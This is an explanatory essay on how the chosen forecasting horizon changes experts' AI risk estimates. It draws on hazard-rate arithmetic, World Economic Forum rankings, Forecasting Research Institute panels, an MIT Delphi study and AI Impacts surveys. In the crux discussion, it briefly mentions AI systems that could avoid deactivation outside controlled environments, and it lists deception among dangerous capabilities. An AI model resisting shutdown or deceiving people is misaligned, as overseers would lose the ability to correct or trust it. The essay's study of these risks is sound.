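# How the choice of forecasting horizon changes which AI risks experts notice

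## What a forecasting horizon is and how it changes a risk estimate

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks adverse outcomes of AI 30th among global risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. Both rankings come from one survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts, which used the same list of risks and changed only the period in the question.

A forecasting horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date by which the event must have happened to count. Someone who in December 2026 gives a probability for "before the end of 2028" is using a horizon of about two years. Every risk estimate has a horizon, even if unstated, and "a 5% chance of catastrophe" means very little until the reader knows what it is. An institution's assessment window is the single horizon it fixes in advance for the risks it assesses.

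Authors use slightly different terms. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav calls the time from forecast to outcome the "range" and keeps "horizon" for the range at which forecasts become no better than random guesses. Most writing on risk uses "horizon" to mean a period with an end date. niplav classes forecasts of less than a year as short-term, one to ten years as mid-range and more than ten years as long-term, so a question about AI catastrophe by 2100 falls well within the long-term category.

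### From hazard rate to probability

The cumulative probability, P(T), is the chance that an event happens at least once before the horizon T. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the event happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, compares the hazard rate to the reading on a car's speedometer, which gives the speed at one instant and may differ at the next.

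The cumulative probability follows from the hazard rate:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

Here T is the horizon in years, t is any moment between now (time 0) and T, and h(t) is the hazard rate at that moment. The integral, ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt, is the total hazard over the whole period, which engineers call the cumulative hazard. The expression exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x.

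We can derive the exponential by dividing the period into many short steps of length Δt. The chance of getting through one step without the event is about 1 − h(t)Δt. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms, which approaches exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt) as the steps shrink. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the same formula for this survival probability. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the event has happened by T.

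If the hazard rate stays at a constant value λ, the integral is λT and the formula becomes P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT), which is the model in NIST's *Exponential*. When λT is small, the probability is close to λT. For example, a hazard of 0.02 a year over two years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.04 and a probability of 3.9%. When λT is large, the probability is well below λT because it cannot exceed 1. A hazard of 0.5 a year over ten years gives a cumulative hazard of 5 and a probability of 99.3%.

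### Three invented risks

The risks in this table are invented, and the units of severity are arbitrary. Multiplying probability by severity is a common way to compare different kinds of risk on one scale.

| | Hazard rate per year | Severity | Probability within 2 years | Probability × severity, 2 years | Probability within 10 years | Probability × severity, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
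| Risk A | 0.5 | 1 | 63% | 0.63 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Risk B | 0.02 | 10 | 3.9% | 0.39 | 18% | 1.8 |
| Risk C | 0 for five years, then 0.01 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 4.9% | 49 |

The risks rank A, B, C at a two-year horizon and C, B, A at a ten-year horizon. A forecaster could fill in both halves of the table without changing any beliefs.

Risk B overtakes Risk A a little before the fifth year, although both hazard rates stay constant. By then Risk A has almost certainly happened, so more time adds very little to its probability, while B's is still climbing in nearly a straight line. But this reversal depends on counting only whether each event happens at least once. If Risk A can recur, as a data breach can, it happens five times in ten years on average, with a total severity of 5. Risk B happens 0.2 times on average, with a total severity of 2, and A stays ahead of B at every horizon. NIST's handbook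 uses hazard rates for things that fail once, and a separate "rate of occurrence of failures" for repairable systems that can fail again. So a reversal like that of A and B may occur only because someone estimated whether each event would happen, when it would have been better to estimate how often.

Risk C's ranking is more robust, because it leads at ten years whether or not repeat occurrences are counted. Its hazard begins after year five, and with a severity of 1,000 it passes both of the other risks within about five weeks. It would score zero over an assessment window of exactly five years, but would rank first if the window were two months longer. Real hazards seldom begin so abruptly, but Risk C resembles the kind of risk many people have in mind when they worry about advanced AI, a harm that today's systems could not cause and later ones might.

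Risk A is the most likely of the three at both horizons, and Risk C is the least likely. When hazard rates are constant, a ranking by probability alone is the same at every horizon. *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning* (Hartig and Drechsler, 2008) makes this point about endangered species: if one option gives a species a better chance of surviving to one date, it also gives it a better chance of surviving to any other date. The choice of horizon causes problems when someone has to combine several risks into one score.

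Their model has a planner who divides a fixed budget between two species. In one case, the first species is badly threatened, the second is fairly safe, and the planner wants as many species as possible to survive until year T. With a short horizon, the best plan spends most of the budget on the threatened species. With a long horizon, it spends most on the safer one, because survival chances shrink exponentially and small yearly differences grow very large. When the planner instead tried to maximise the chance that both species survive, the horizon made no difference. The effect of a horizon on priorities therefore depends on the planner's objective as well as the horizon's length. Hartig and Drechsler call the choice of horizon "a normative decision" that science cannot settle.

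The formula can also convert probabilities into hazard rates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100, made in a tournament on existential risk, and uses them to derive an added danger per year. The same method is useful for AI. For example, an expert might give some AI disaster a 1% chance within two years and a 20% chance within ten. Under a constant hazard, 1% in two years would grow to only 4.9% in ten. To reach 20%, the hazard has to average about 0.5% a year for the first two years and about 2.7% a year for the remaining eight. If the two answers are coherent, the expert expects the danger to become roughly five times as great, which can't be inferred from either answer alone.

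### Four things a forecasting horizon is not

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some capability will arrive. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a survey of the Institute's panel in April and May 2026. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of human professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier.

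Forecasters answer a timeline question with a date or a spread of dates, whereas the person asking a risk question chooses the horizon. A timeline affects the risk estimate because it helps determine the shape of h(t). If a harm requires AGI, for example, its hazard is zero until AGI arrives. Multiplying the Institute's medians gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this is a rough procedure because the median respondent may differ between questions. Two experts who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether AI belongs on a list of major risks if one is thinking about 2028 and the other about 2050.

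A discount rate sets how much a future harm counts compared with the same harm today. Hartig and Drechsler observe that a short horizon acts much like heavy discounting. A horizon can be seen as a very crude discount that gives full weight to everything before T and none to anything after it. If we remove the horizon from the three invented risks and instead discount future harm continuously at a steep 20% a year, Risk C still scores about 17.5, against 0.9 for Risk B and 0.7 for Risk A. With a two-year horizon, Risk C scores zero. People who reject discounting on moral grounds may therefore apply a much harsher discount without noticing when they accept a two-year question.

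A planning horizon is the time between deciding to act and having the result in place. The danger from Risk C begins in year five, so if protection against it takes six years, a government that starts today will finish a year late. Yet an assessment with a two-year window would correctly report a probability of zero. An institution that wants warning in time to act needs a forecasting horizon longer than its planning horizon, and how much longer depends on how long the protection has to last.

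In writing about AI, a forecasting horizon is most likely to be confused with the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. METR has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve that relates each agent's success rate to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The estimates are also imprecise. In a note that METR (2026) published, one of the measure's main authors cites a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for the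 model Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), readers often misinterpreted the original plot, and METR's newer results, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, use a suite with much longer tasks.

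One question can involve both kinds of horizon. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest 80% time horizon of any AI model would be by the end of the year, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. The forecasting horizon was about eight months, and the 3.4 hours were the length of a task.

The same mathematics applies to both kinds of horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a model in which an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute of a task's length. This is the exponential formula above, with task length in place of calendar time, and it implies that the agent's 80% time horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. The model's fit to real agents is doubtful in places. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26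 AIs and found that tasks barely become harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which does not fit well with a constant hazard per minute. The hazard of an agent failing at a long task also does not directly measure the hazard of a catastrophe in a given year.

### How a horizon changes what people notice

One way the horizon changes a risk estimate is through arithmetic, as in the three invented risks. A longer horizon gives each event more time to happen, and if the hazard rises over time, it also includes later years that are more dangerous. When this is the only effect, one person's answers at different horizons all fit a single hazard curve. Someone who expects little harm from AI by 2028 and a great deal by 2036 may therefore be consistent.

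The wording of a question can also change the estimate. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded, when the thing asked about is the same. In 2026, "by the end of 2036" and "within the next ten years" cover practically the same period, so a large gap between the answers would have to come from the wording. Survey designers can also choose whether to ask for a probability or a date. A fixed-years question gives a date and asks for a probability, while a fixed-probabilities question gives a probability and asks for a date. If an expert says 30% by 2040 but then names 2055 as the year when the chance reaches 30%, no hazard curve can fit both answers. No hazard curve can fit a probability that falls as the horizon grows either, because a cumulative probability can only rise or stay level.

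In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of a longer period from the effect of how respondents interpret the question. "Adverse outcomes of AI" may bring to mind faulty chatbots over two years, and mass unemployment or loss of control over ten. If so, respondents are judging different events as well as different periods. We can't tell from the Forum's survey whether this happened, because it reports only ranks and severity scores for a broad category, not probabilities. A risk can also rise in the ranking because respondents rate other risks as less severe.

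Institutional rules differ from both because they can exclude a risk regardless of what anyone believes about it. An official might be sure that Risk C is the gravest danger and still have to omit it from a list with a two-year window. Some rules also depend on the type of risk. The UK government, for instance, separates acute risks (discrete events that need an emergency response) from chronic ones (lasting challenges that develop slowly). The absence of an AI risk from an official list is weak evidence about what the officials think, unless one knows the list's rules.

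### Judging the forecasts and the forecasters

All of this takes the probabilities as given. Their accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. niplav gives an example in which two people give a probability of rain for a day that stays dry. The one who said 30% scores 0.09, and the one who said 10% scores 0.01. A 95% forecast of warm weather that never comes scores 0.90. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

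Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, because someone who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

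Neither measure works well for rare disasters. If a disaster doesn't happen, a person who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and a person who gave it 5% scores 0.0025, a tiny difference given that their estimates differ fivefold. Checking calibration at 1% takes hundreds of comparable forecasts. Forecasts also can't be scored until the outcome is known, so a forecast of whether a disaster will happen by 2100 can't be scored until then unless the disaster happens first.

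For that reason, researchers often judge the forecaster instead of the forecast. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Domain experts are selected for their knowledge of a study's subject, such as AI. The superforecasters' record is evidence of skill at short horizons, but it is uncertain how far that skill carries over to a question about 2050.

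Another approach is to pool many people's judgement. In the Delphi method, an organiser questions experts over several rounds, keeps their answers anonymous, and shows them a summary of the group's answers and reasons between rounds so they can revise their own. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change their minds more easily and a famous participant is less likely to dominate. The answers often converge, but they don't necessarily become more accurate. The organiser sets the horizon before the first round, so a panel asked about the next two years could agree completely on Risks A and B without ever discussing Risk C.

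## How experts' rankings and probabilities of AI risk differ between horizons

### Ranks and the scores behind them

The World Economic Forum's survey also ranks risks for 2026 alone, and adverse outcomes of AI came 8th of 33, compared with 30th for the next two years and 5th for the next ten. Taken at face value, these ranks make little sense, because the danger would be serious this year, almost negligible up to 2028 and serious again by 2036, even though the period up to 2028 includes 2026.

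The oddity arises because the survey asked different questions about different periods. For 2026, the World Economic Forum asked each respondent to pick the one risk most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale, and ranked the risks by number of picks. About 4% picked AI, or some fifty of the 1,302 respondents. For the two longer periods, respondents rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the ratings. A risk that a small group considers the worst can rank high in a count of first choices, but an average favours risks that most people consider fairly bad. Geoeconomic confrontation and armed conflict between states received 32% of the picks for 2026, and the rest were spread so thinly that fifty people were enough to put AI in 8th place. If half of them had chosen something else, AI would have dropped out of the top ten.

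Another World Economic Forum survey also covered a two-year period but asked different people a different question. More than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country in that time. AI came first in three countries and made the top five in twenty. AI's ranking of 30th over two years is therefore the result of one survey, not the general view of what AI might do by 2028.

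The two-year and ten-year ranks come from the same question, so it is fair to compare them. The ranks are based on average severity scores, and AI's score rose by 1.78 points, from 3.50 at the two-year horizon to 5.28 at the ten-year horizon. Geoeconomic confrontation was the only risk whose score fell, so AI's climb isn't a side effect of lower scores for other risks.

Ranks exaggerate small differences in score. On the ten-year list, AI is 14 places above geoeconomic confrontation, which ranked 19th with a score of 4.57, and the gap between them averages about a twentieth of a point per place. With some 1,100 people rating and a typical spread of about 1.5 points, the sampling error of each average is nearly as large, so a difference of one place means very little. AI's climb of 25 places is far too big to be noise. It was the largest climb of any risk, but biodiversity loss rose more in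 severity than any other risk. It went from 26th to 2nd, which left it almost no room to climb further.

Most respondents were not AI specialists. The Forum drew them from its own network, and 38% worked in business and 24% in academia. Their ratings are much better evidence of what well-connected generalists worry about than of what AI will do.

The AI risk also overlaps with other entries on the World Economic Forum's list. The Forum defines it broadly, as negative consequences of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. That would include AI-made propaganda, which also fits under misinformation and disinformation, and AI-assisted hacking, which also fits under cyber insecurity. The Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) ranks misinformation and disinformation 2nd over two years and 4th over ten, and cyber insecurity 6th and 8th. Someone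 who expects a great many deepfakes before 2028 might give misinformation a 7 and AI a 2. The Forum itself suggests that respondents may see AI as a distant risk or as part of more current ones.

This probably explains some of AI's low two-year rank, but it can't fully explain the climb, because misinformation and cyber insecurity are still separate entries on the ten-year list. Respondents must either expect later AI harms that they don't file under those headings, or have stopped filing AI harms there. Unemployment also has its own entry, but it slips from 13th to 14th while AI rises sharply, so people who fear that AI will take jobs by 2036 seem to have recorded that fear under AI.

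The Forum also asked about technology as a whole, so respondents could not move harms from one entry to another. The share expecting a calm or stable technological outlook was 32% over two years and 18% over ten. Respondents expect technology to become more dangerous, but this change is much smaller than the 25-place shift in the ranking. The pattern also appeared in the Forum's 2022 results, where the only technological risks in the top ten were cyber insecurity, 7th over two years, and "adverse tech advances", 8th over ten.

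### How much of the rise is just more time

Probabilities for several dates, unlike severity ratings, are easy to convert into hazard rates. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such probabilities between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the ninth wave of the same panel that supplied its AGI timelines. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, the panel's founding paper, describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, who answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

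The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the wave's results. One question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered it for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

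The table gives the median expert's probabilities and the yearly rates they imply. To get the rates, we convert each probability P into a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − P), subtract the cumulative hazard for the previous date, and divide by the years in between. We assume each deadline falls at the end of the year, so the first period is about four and a half years long.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
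|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, median probability | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Slow progress, yearly rate since the previous date | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid progress, median probability | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid progress, yearly rate since the previous date | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In the rapid scenario, the yearly rate barely changes before 2050. The rise from 1% to 5% therefore comes from the longer window and is not evidence that AI becomes more dangerous after 2030. After 2050 the rate roughly halves. If it had stayed at 0.22%, the probability by 2100 would be about 15%, rather than the median of 10%.

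In the slow scenario, by contrast, a constant rate of 0.018% a year would give 0.43% by 2050, but the median is 1%. A little over a third of the increase comes from the longer window, and the rest comes from a yearly rate that rises about 2.5-fold. We would expect this rise if the danger depends on capability, because when AI in 2030 is still an assistant, most of the risk has to come from systems that people build later.

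The rate might fall after 2050 because forecasters think that a society which has lived with powerful AI for decades will have learned to manage it. It would also fall if a forecaster didn't know whether the danger was real. For example, someone might give a 13% chance that rapid AI progress creates a constant danger of 2% a year, and an 87% chance that it creates none. Each year without a catastrophe would be mild evidence that there is no danger, so this person's overall rate would gradually fall. Their probabilities would be 1.1% by 2030, 5.0% by 2050 and 10.1% by 2100, almost exactly the panel's medians. A falling rate therefore needn't mean that anyone expects the world to get safer, though this match doesn't prove that the experts reason this way.

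These rates are rough. The medians may trace a curve that no single expert holds, and forecasters like round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10. The rates also depend on how forecasters read "by 2030". If they took it to mean the start of that year, the first-period rates would be 0.023% and 0.29%, and the rapid scenario would show a falling rate from the outset. Under either reading, that scenario shows no sign of a hazard that rises after 2030.

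The choice of scenario matters about as much as the choice of date. The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five, which is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio of the medians is 12.5. The median forecast is 1% both for 2050 with slow progress and for 2030 with rapid progress, so two experts could agree on that number while thinking about dates twenty years apart.

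The assumed pace of AI progress also affects how AI ranks among other dangers. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Both shares are for risk by 2100, so a long horizon doesn't by itself make AI the top-ranked risk.

### Similar windows, very different numbers

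Another large group of experts had given far higher probabilities for 2030 a few months earlier. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. The study had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and the forecasts ran to September 2030. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

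The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Of the five most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest reported probability at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Both figures fell to 12% in a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

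Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities of the 18 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe. They never asked experts for the joint probability, the outcomes are likely to be correlated, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were instead independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%.

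Even a single risk at 21.5% is far above the 0.08% to 1% that the Institute's panel gave for 2030. Much of this gap comes from how catastrophe was defined. The panel's question required the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, any of the following was enough: more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

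The Institute's panel also estimated the chance of a much less severe event, which makes a fairer comparison. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Assuming such an event occurs, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives an overall chance of about 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

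| | What had to happen | Window | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or civilisation-scale intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | Five years, to September 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, from any AI-driven event | About five and a half years, to 2031 | 15.5% (product of medians) |
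| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of people die, rapid progress | About four and a half years, to 2030 | 1% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of people die, slow progress | About four and a half years, to 2030 | 0.08% (median) |

The probability in the second row is lower than the one the Delphi experts gave to dangerous capabilities alone, even though it should be the highest in the table. Its death threshold is 20,000 times lower than the Delphi study's, its money threshold is the same, and it covers every kind of AI-driven event. The horizon can't explain the difference, because the second row's window is slightly longer, which should make its probability higher.

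One possible reason is that the Institute asked only about deaths and money, while the Delphi experts could also count intangible harm, such as the end of democratic government without much bloodshed.

The Institute also asked about an *event*, while Saeri and colleagues asked how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years. This difference matters a lot for risks that build up slowly. Environmental harm from AI kept a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, and hardly any respondents can have been imagining a single event. During pilot tests, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year, but a loss of $20 billion a year still reaches the new threshold in five years. The FBI's total for losses from all cyber-enabled crime in 2025 was nearly $21 billion. AI was behind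 only part of that, but steady losses on this scale could count as "catastrophic" under the rubric without any single event that people would call a catastrophe.

The choice of average also matters, because the Delphi figures are means and the Institute's are medians. If eight experts say 2% and two say 50%, the median is 2% and the mean is 11.6%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes, and this kind of disagreement can put a mean far above a median.

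The answer format may also have pushed the numbers up. People who divide points among boxes tend to leave something in every box, and an even split would put 20% in the top one. This may explain why the minimum is 5%, even for unequal performance across groups, meaning AI that works less well for some kinds of people than for others. That harm is real, but a 5% chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2030, even after mitigation, is hard to take literally.

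To qualify for the Delphi study, people needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves through a public form. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions participants who work at the UK and Korean AI safety institutes and others who manage AI risk at large companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks.

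This is a plausible source of higher numbers, but specialists aren't more pessimistic than generalists on every question. On the Institute's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, the median superforecaster gave 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. If specialists are more pessimistic, it is mainly about the most extreme outcomes. Superforecasters in an earlier tournament on existential risk also gave those outcomes much lower probabilities than domain experts did.

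In the Delphi study, experts rated the risks in their own subjects, and all of them could also pick, from the full list, the three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came 8th, although it was only 20th by severity. As in the Forum's survey, the order changed when choices from a list replaced averaged ratings, but here the horizon stayed the same. The format and the respondents changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

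Nobody has yet asked either panel the other's questions, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The differences in definition and averaging look large enough to account for most of it. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that would treat 2% and 20% as consistent.

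### When the outcome changes along with the horizon

In a 2023 experiment, experts who disagreed about AI risk this century seemed to disagree much less about the risk over the next thousand years. The experiment was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people and had them read, debate and forecast for eight weeks (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*). *Risk Analysis* published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

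Eleven of the participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven, all domain experts, were concerned. Staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants. The project deliberately selected people who disagree, so the groups' medians don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general.

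The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either a population below one million or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance by 2100 at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public gave AI risk after GPT-4's release, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

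The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Those effects included extinction, a halving of the human population, and a drop in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

The longer horizon may not explain this agreement, because the outcome changed too. At a constant rate of risk, more time alone would have driven the groups further apart. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5% over a thousand years, while the concerned group's 20% would grow to about 94%.

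So something else must explain why the sceptics' estimate rises to 30%. They may expect the danger to begin after 2100, or they may think that AI could make human life much worse without ending it. By contrast, a concerned participant who gives 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100 and 40% for all severe outcomes over a thousand years assigns half of the total to existential catastrophe in the first 77 years or so.

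The researchers also asked for the chance that, by 2100, more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The concerned group's figure was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, but only 32 times for mass death. In percentage points, however, the gap grew from about 20 to 31. So a less extreme outcome brings the groups closer in relative terms, even when the horizon stays the same. To find out how much the horizon contributed, the researchers would have needed to ask about the severe outcomes by 2100 too, or about existential catastrophe over a thousand years.

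Many of the sceptics considered even their own low forecasts worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." So two people can give very different probabilities and still want the same attention paid to AI.

### What 2030 can settle about 2100

The participants also spent much of their time looking for cruxes. In this project, a crux is a question that will be answered fairly soon, usually by 2030, and whose answer would change someone's belief about catastrophe by 2100. Good cruxes would let people learn something about a distant risk from forecasts that can be scored within a few years.

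The report's example shows how to measure how much the answer to a question would change a participant's estimate of risk. A concerned participant puts existential catastrophe at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. It has to equal the starting estimate, because someone who expected the evidence to lower their estimate on average should already have lowered it. In the matching example, a sceptic starts at 1% and considers a question with the same 20% chance of a yes. A yes would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%.

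A question that changes forecasts by this much is only about 5–10% as informative as an oracle that could reveal whether AI will cause a catastrophe, though the changes may look substantial, especially the fall from 25% to 6.2%. At least half of the people in each group had a crux that was at least this informative.

It is easier to change each person's estimate than to narrow the gap between people. One of the best cruxes for narrowing the gap was whether ARC Evals (now METR) would find before 2030 that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities, including the ability to avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of participants, learning the answer would reduce the gap on average from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by a little over 5%.

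Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose the two examples above concerned the same question, and both people gave a 20% chance of a yes. The gap between them would shrink from 24 points to about 3 if the answer were yes, and grow to about 29 if it were no. Since a no is four times as likely, the expected gap is still 24 points. As long as neither person's estimate overtakes the other's, a crux can reduce the expected gap only if the two sides give it different probabilities. They must therefore disagree about what will happen by 2030, and that disagreement must also affect their forecasts for 2100.

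The questions about 2030 that the researchers examined left most of the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned participants over 2100 unexplained. The two groups differed more about how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. It is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would show which starting point is better.

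A short assessment window can therefore hide disagreement about later risks. The two groups could give similar answers about 2030 even though their estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150.

Even a major event can be uninformative about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the code and data behind the study, includes an imaginary forecaster called Eve, who gives a 3% chance of AI doom. Eve also gives a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Such a breach could move cyber risk to the top of every two-year list, but Eve's estimate of doom would still be 3%, so the question has no value as a crux.

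## Whether wording a question with a different date changes the answer

An expert who pays attention to dates should consider AI-caused extinction no more likely in the next century than over all of time. AI Impacts, a research group, came closest to testing whether AI experts do this. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, and gave randomly chosen groups different wordings of similar questions. The researchers' forecasts are now badly out of date, especially for mathematics, but the experiments are still good evidence of how experts respond to wording.

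### The same risk with and without a date

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. For others, it added "within the next 100 years". It asked a third group about a narrower cause, human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and gave no date.

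| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding the date left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. From the standard deviations reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), we calculate a 95% confidence interval for that decrease of about −0.3 to 3.9 points. The date may therefore have had no effect, or it may have lowered the mean by as much as a quarter.

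Respondents may have ignored the date, or they may have decided that it hardly mattered because they place nearly all of the risk within a century. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the danger comes with such machines or soon after, little of it falls after 2123. This view requires the yearly risk to fall almost to zero eventually, because a constant yearly risk, however small, would bring the probability close to 100% over unlimited time. Respondents who saw no date may also have assumed one, such as "this century", and so answered much the same question as everyone else.

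Asking another random group about the next ten years would help distinguish these readings. If respondents ignore dates, the median should stay near 5%. If they think the risk depends on HLMI, the median should fall to roughly 1%, because the same forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2031 at only about 20%. Asking about the next thousand years would be much less useful, since both readings predict about 5%.

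Answers to the version about losing control give some reason to suspect that respondents were inattentive. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, and AI Impacts had found the same medians in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes the event easier to imagine. Respondents who gave a higher answer because the question was narrower were not working out which futures each wording covers, and they may have been just as careless about the date.

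In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher, Katja Grace, treats the similar answers as a sign of robustness. Grace argues that a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance overall, so researchers' median estimate of the overall risk is 5% or more. This inference is valid if people who said 5% for the century meant the century. The similarity between versions can't confirm that they did, because the answers would also have been similar if people hadn't noticed the date.

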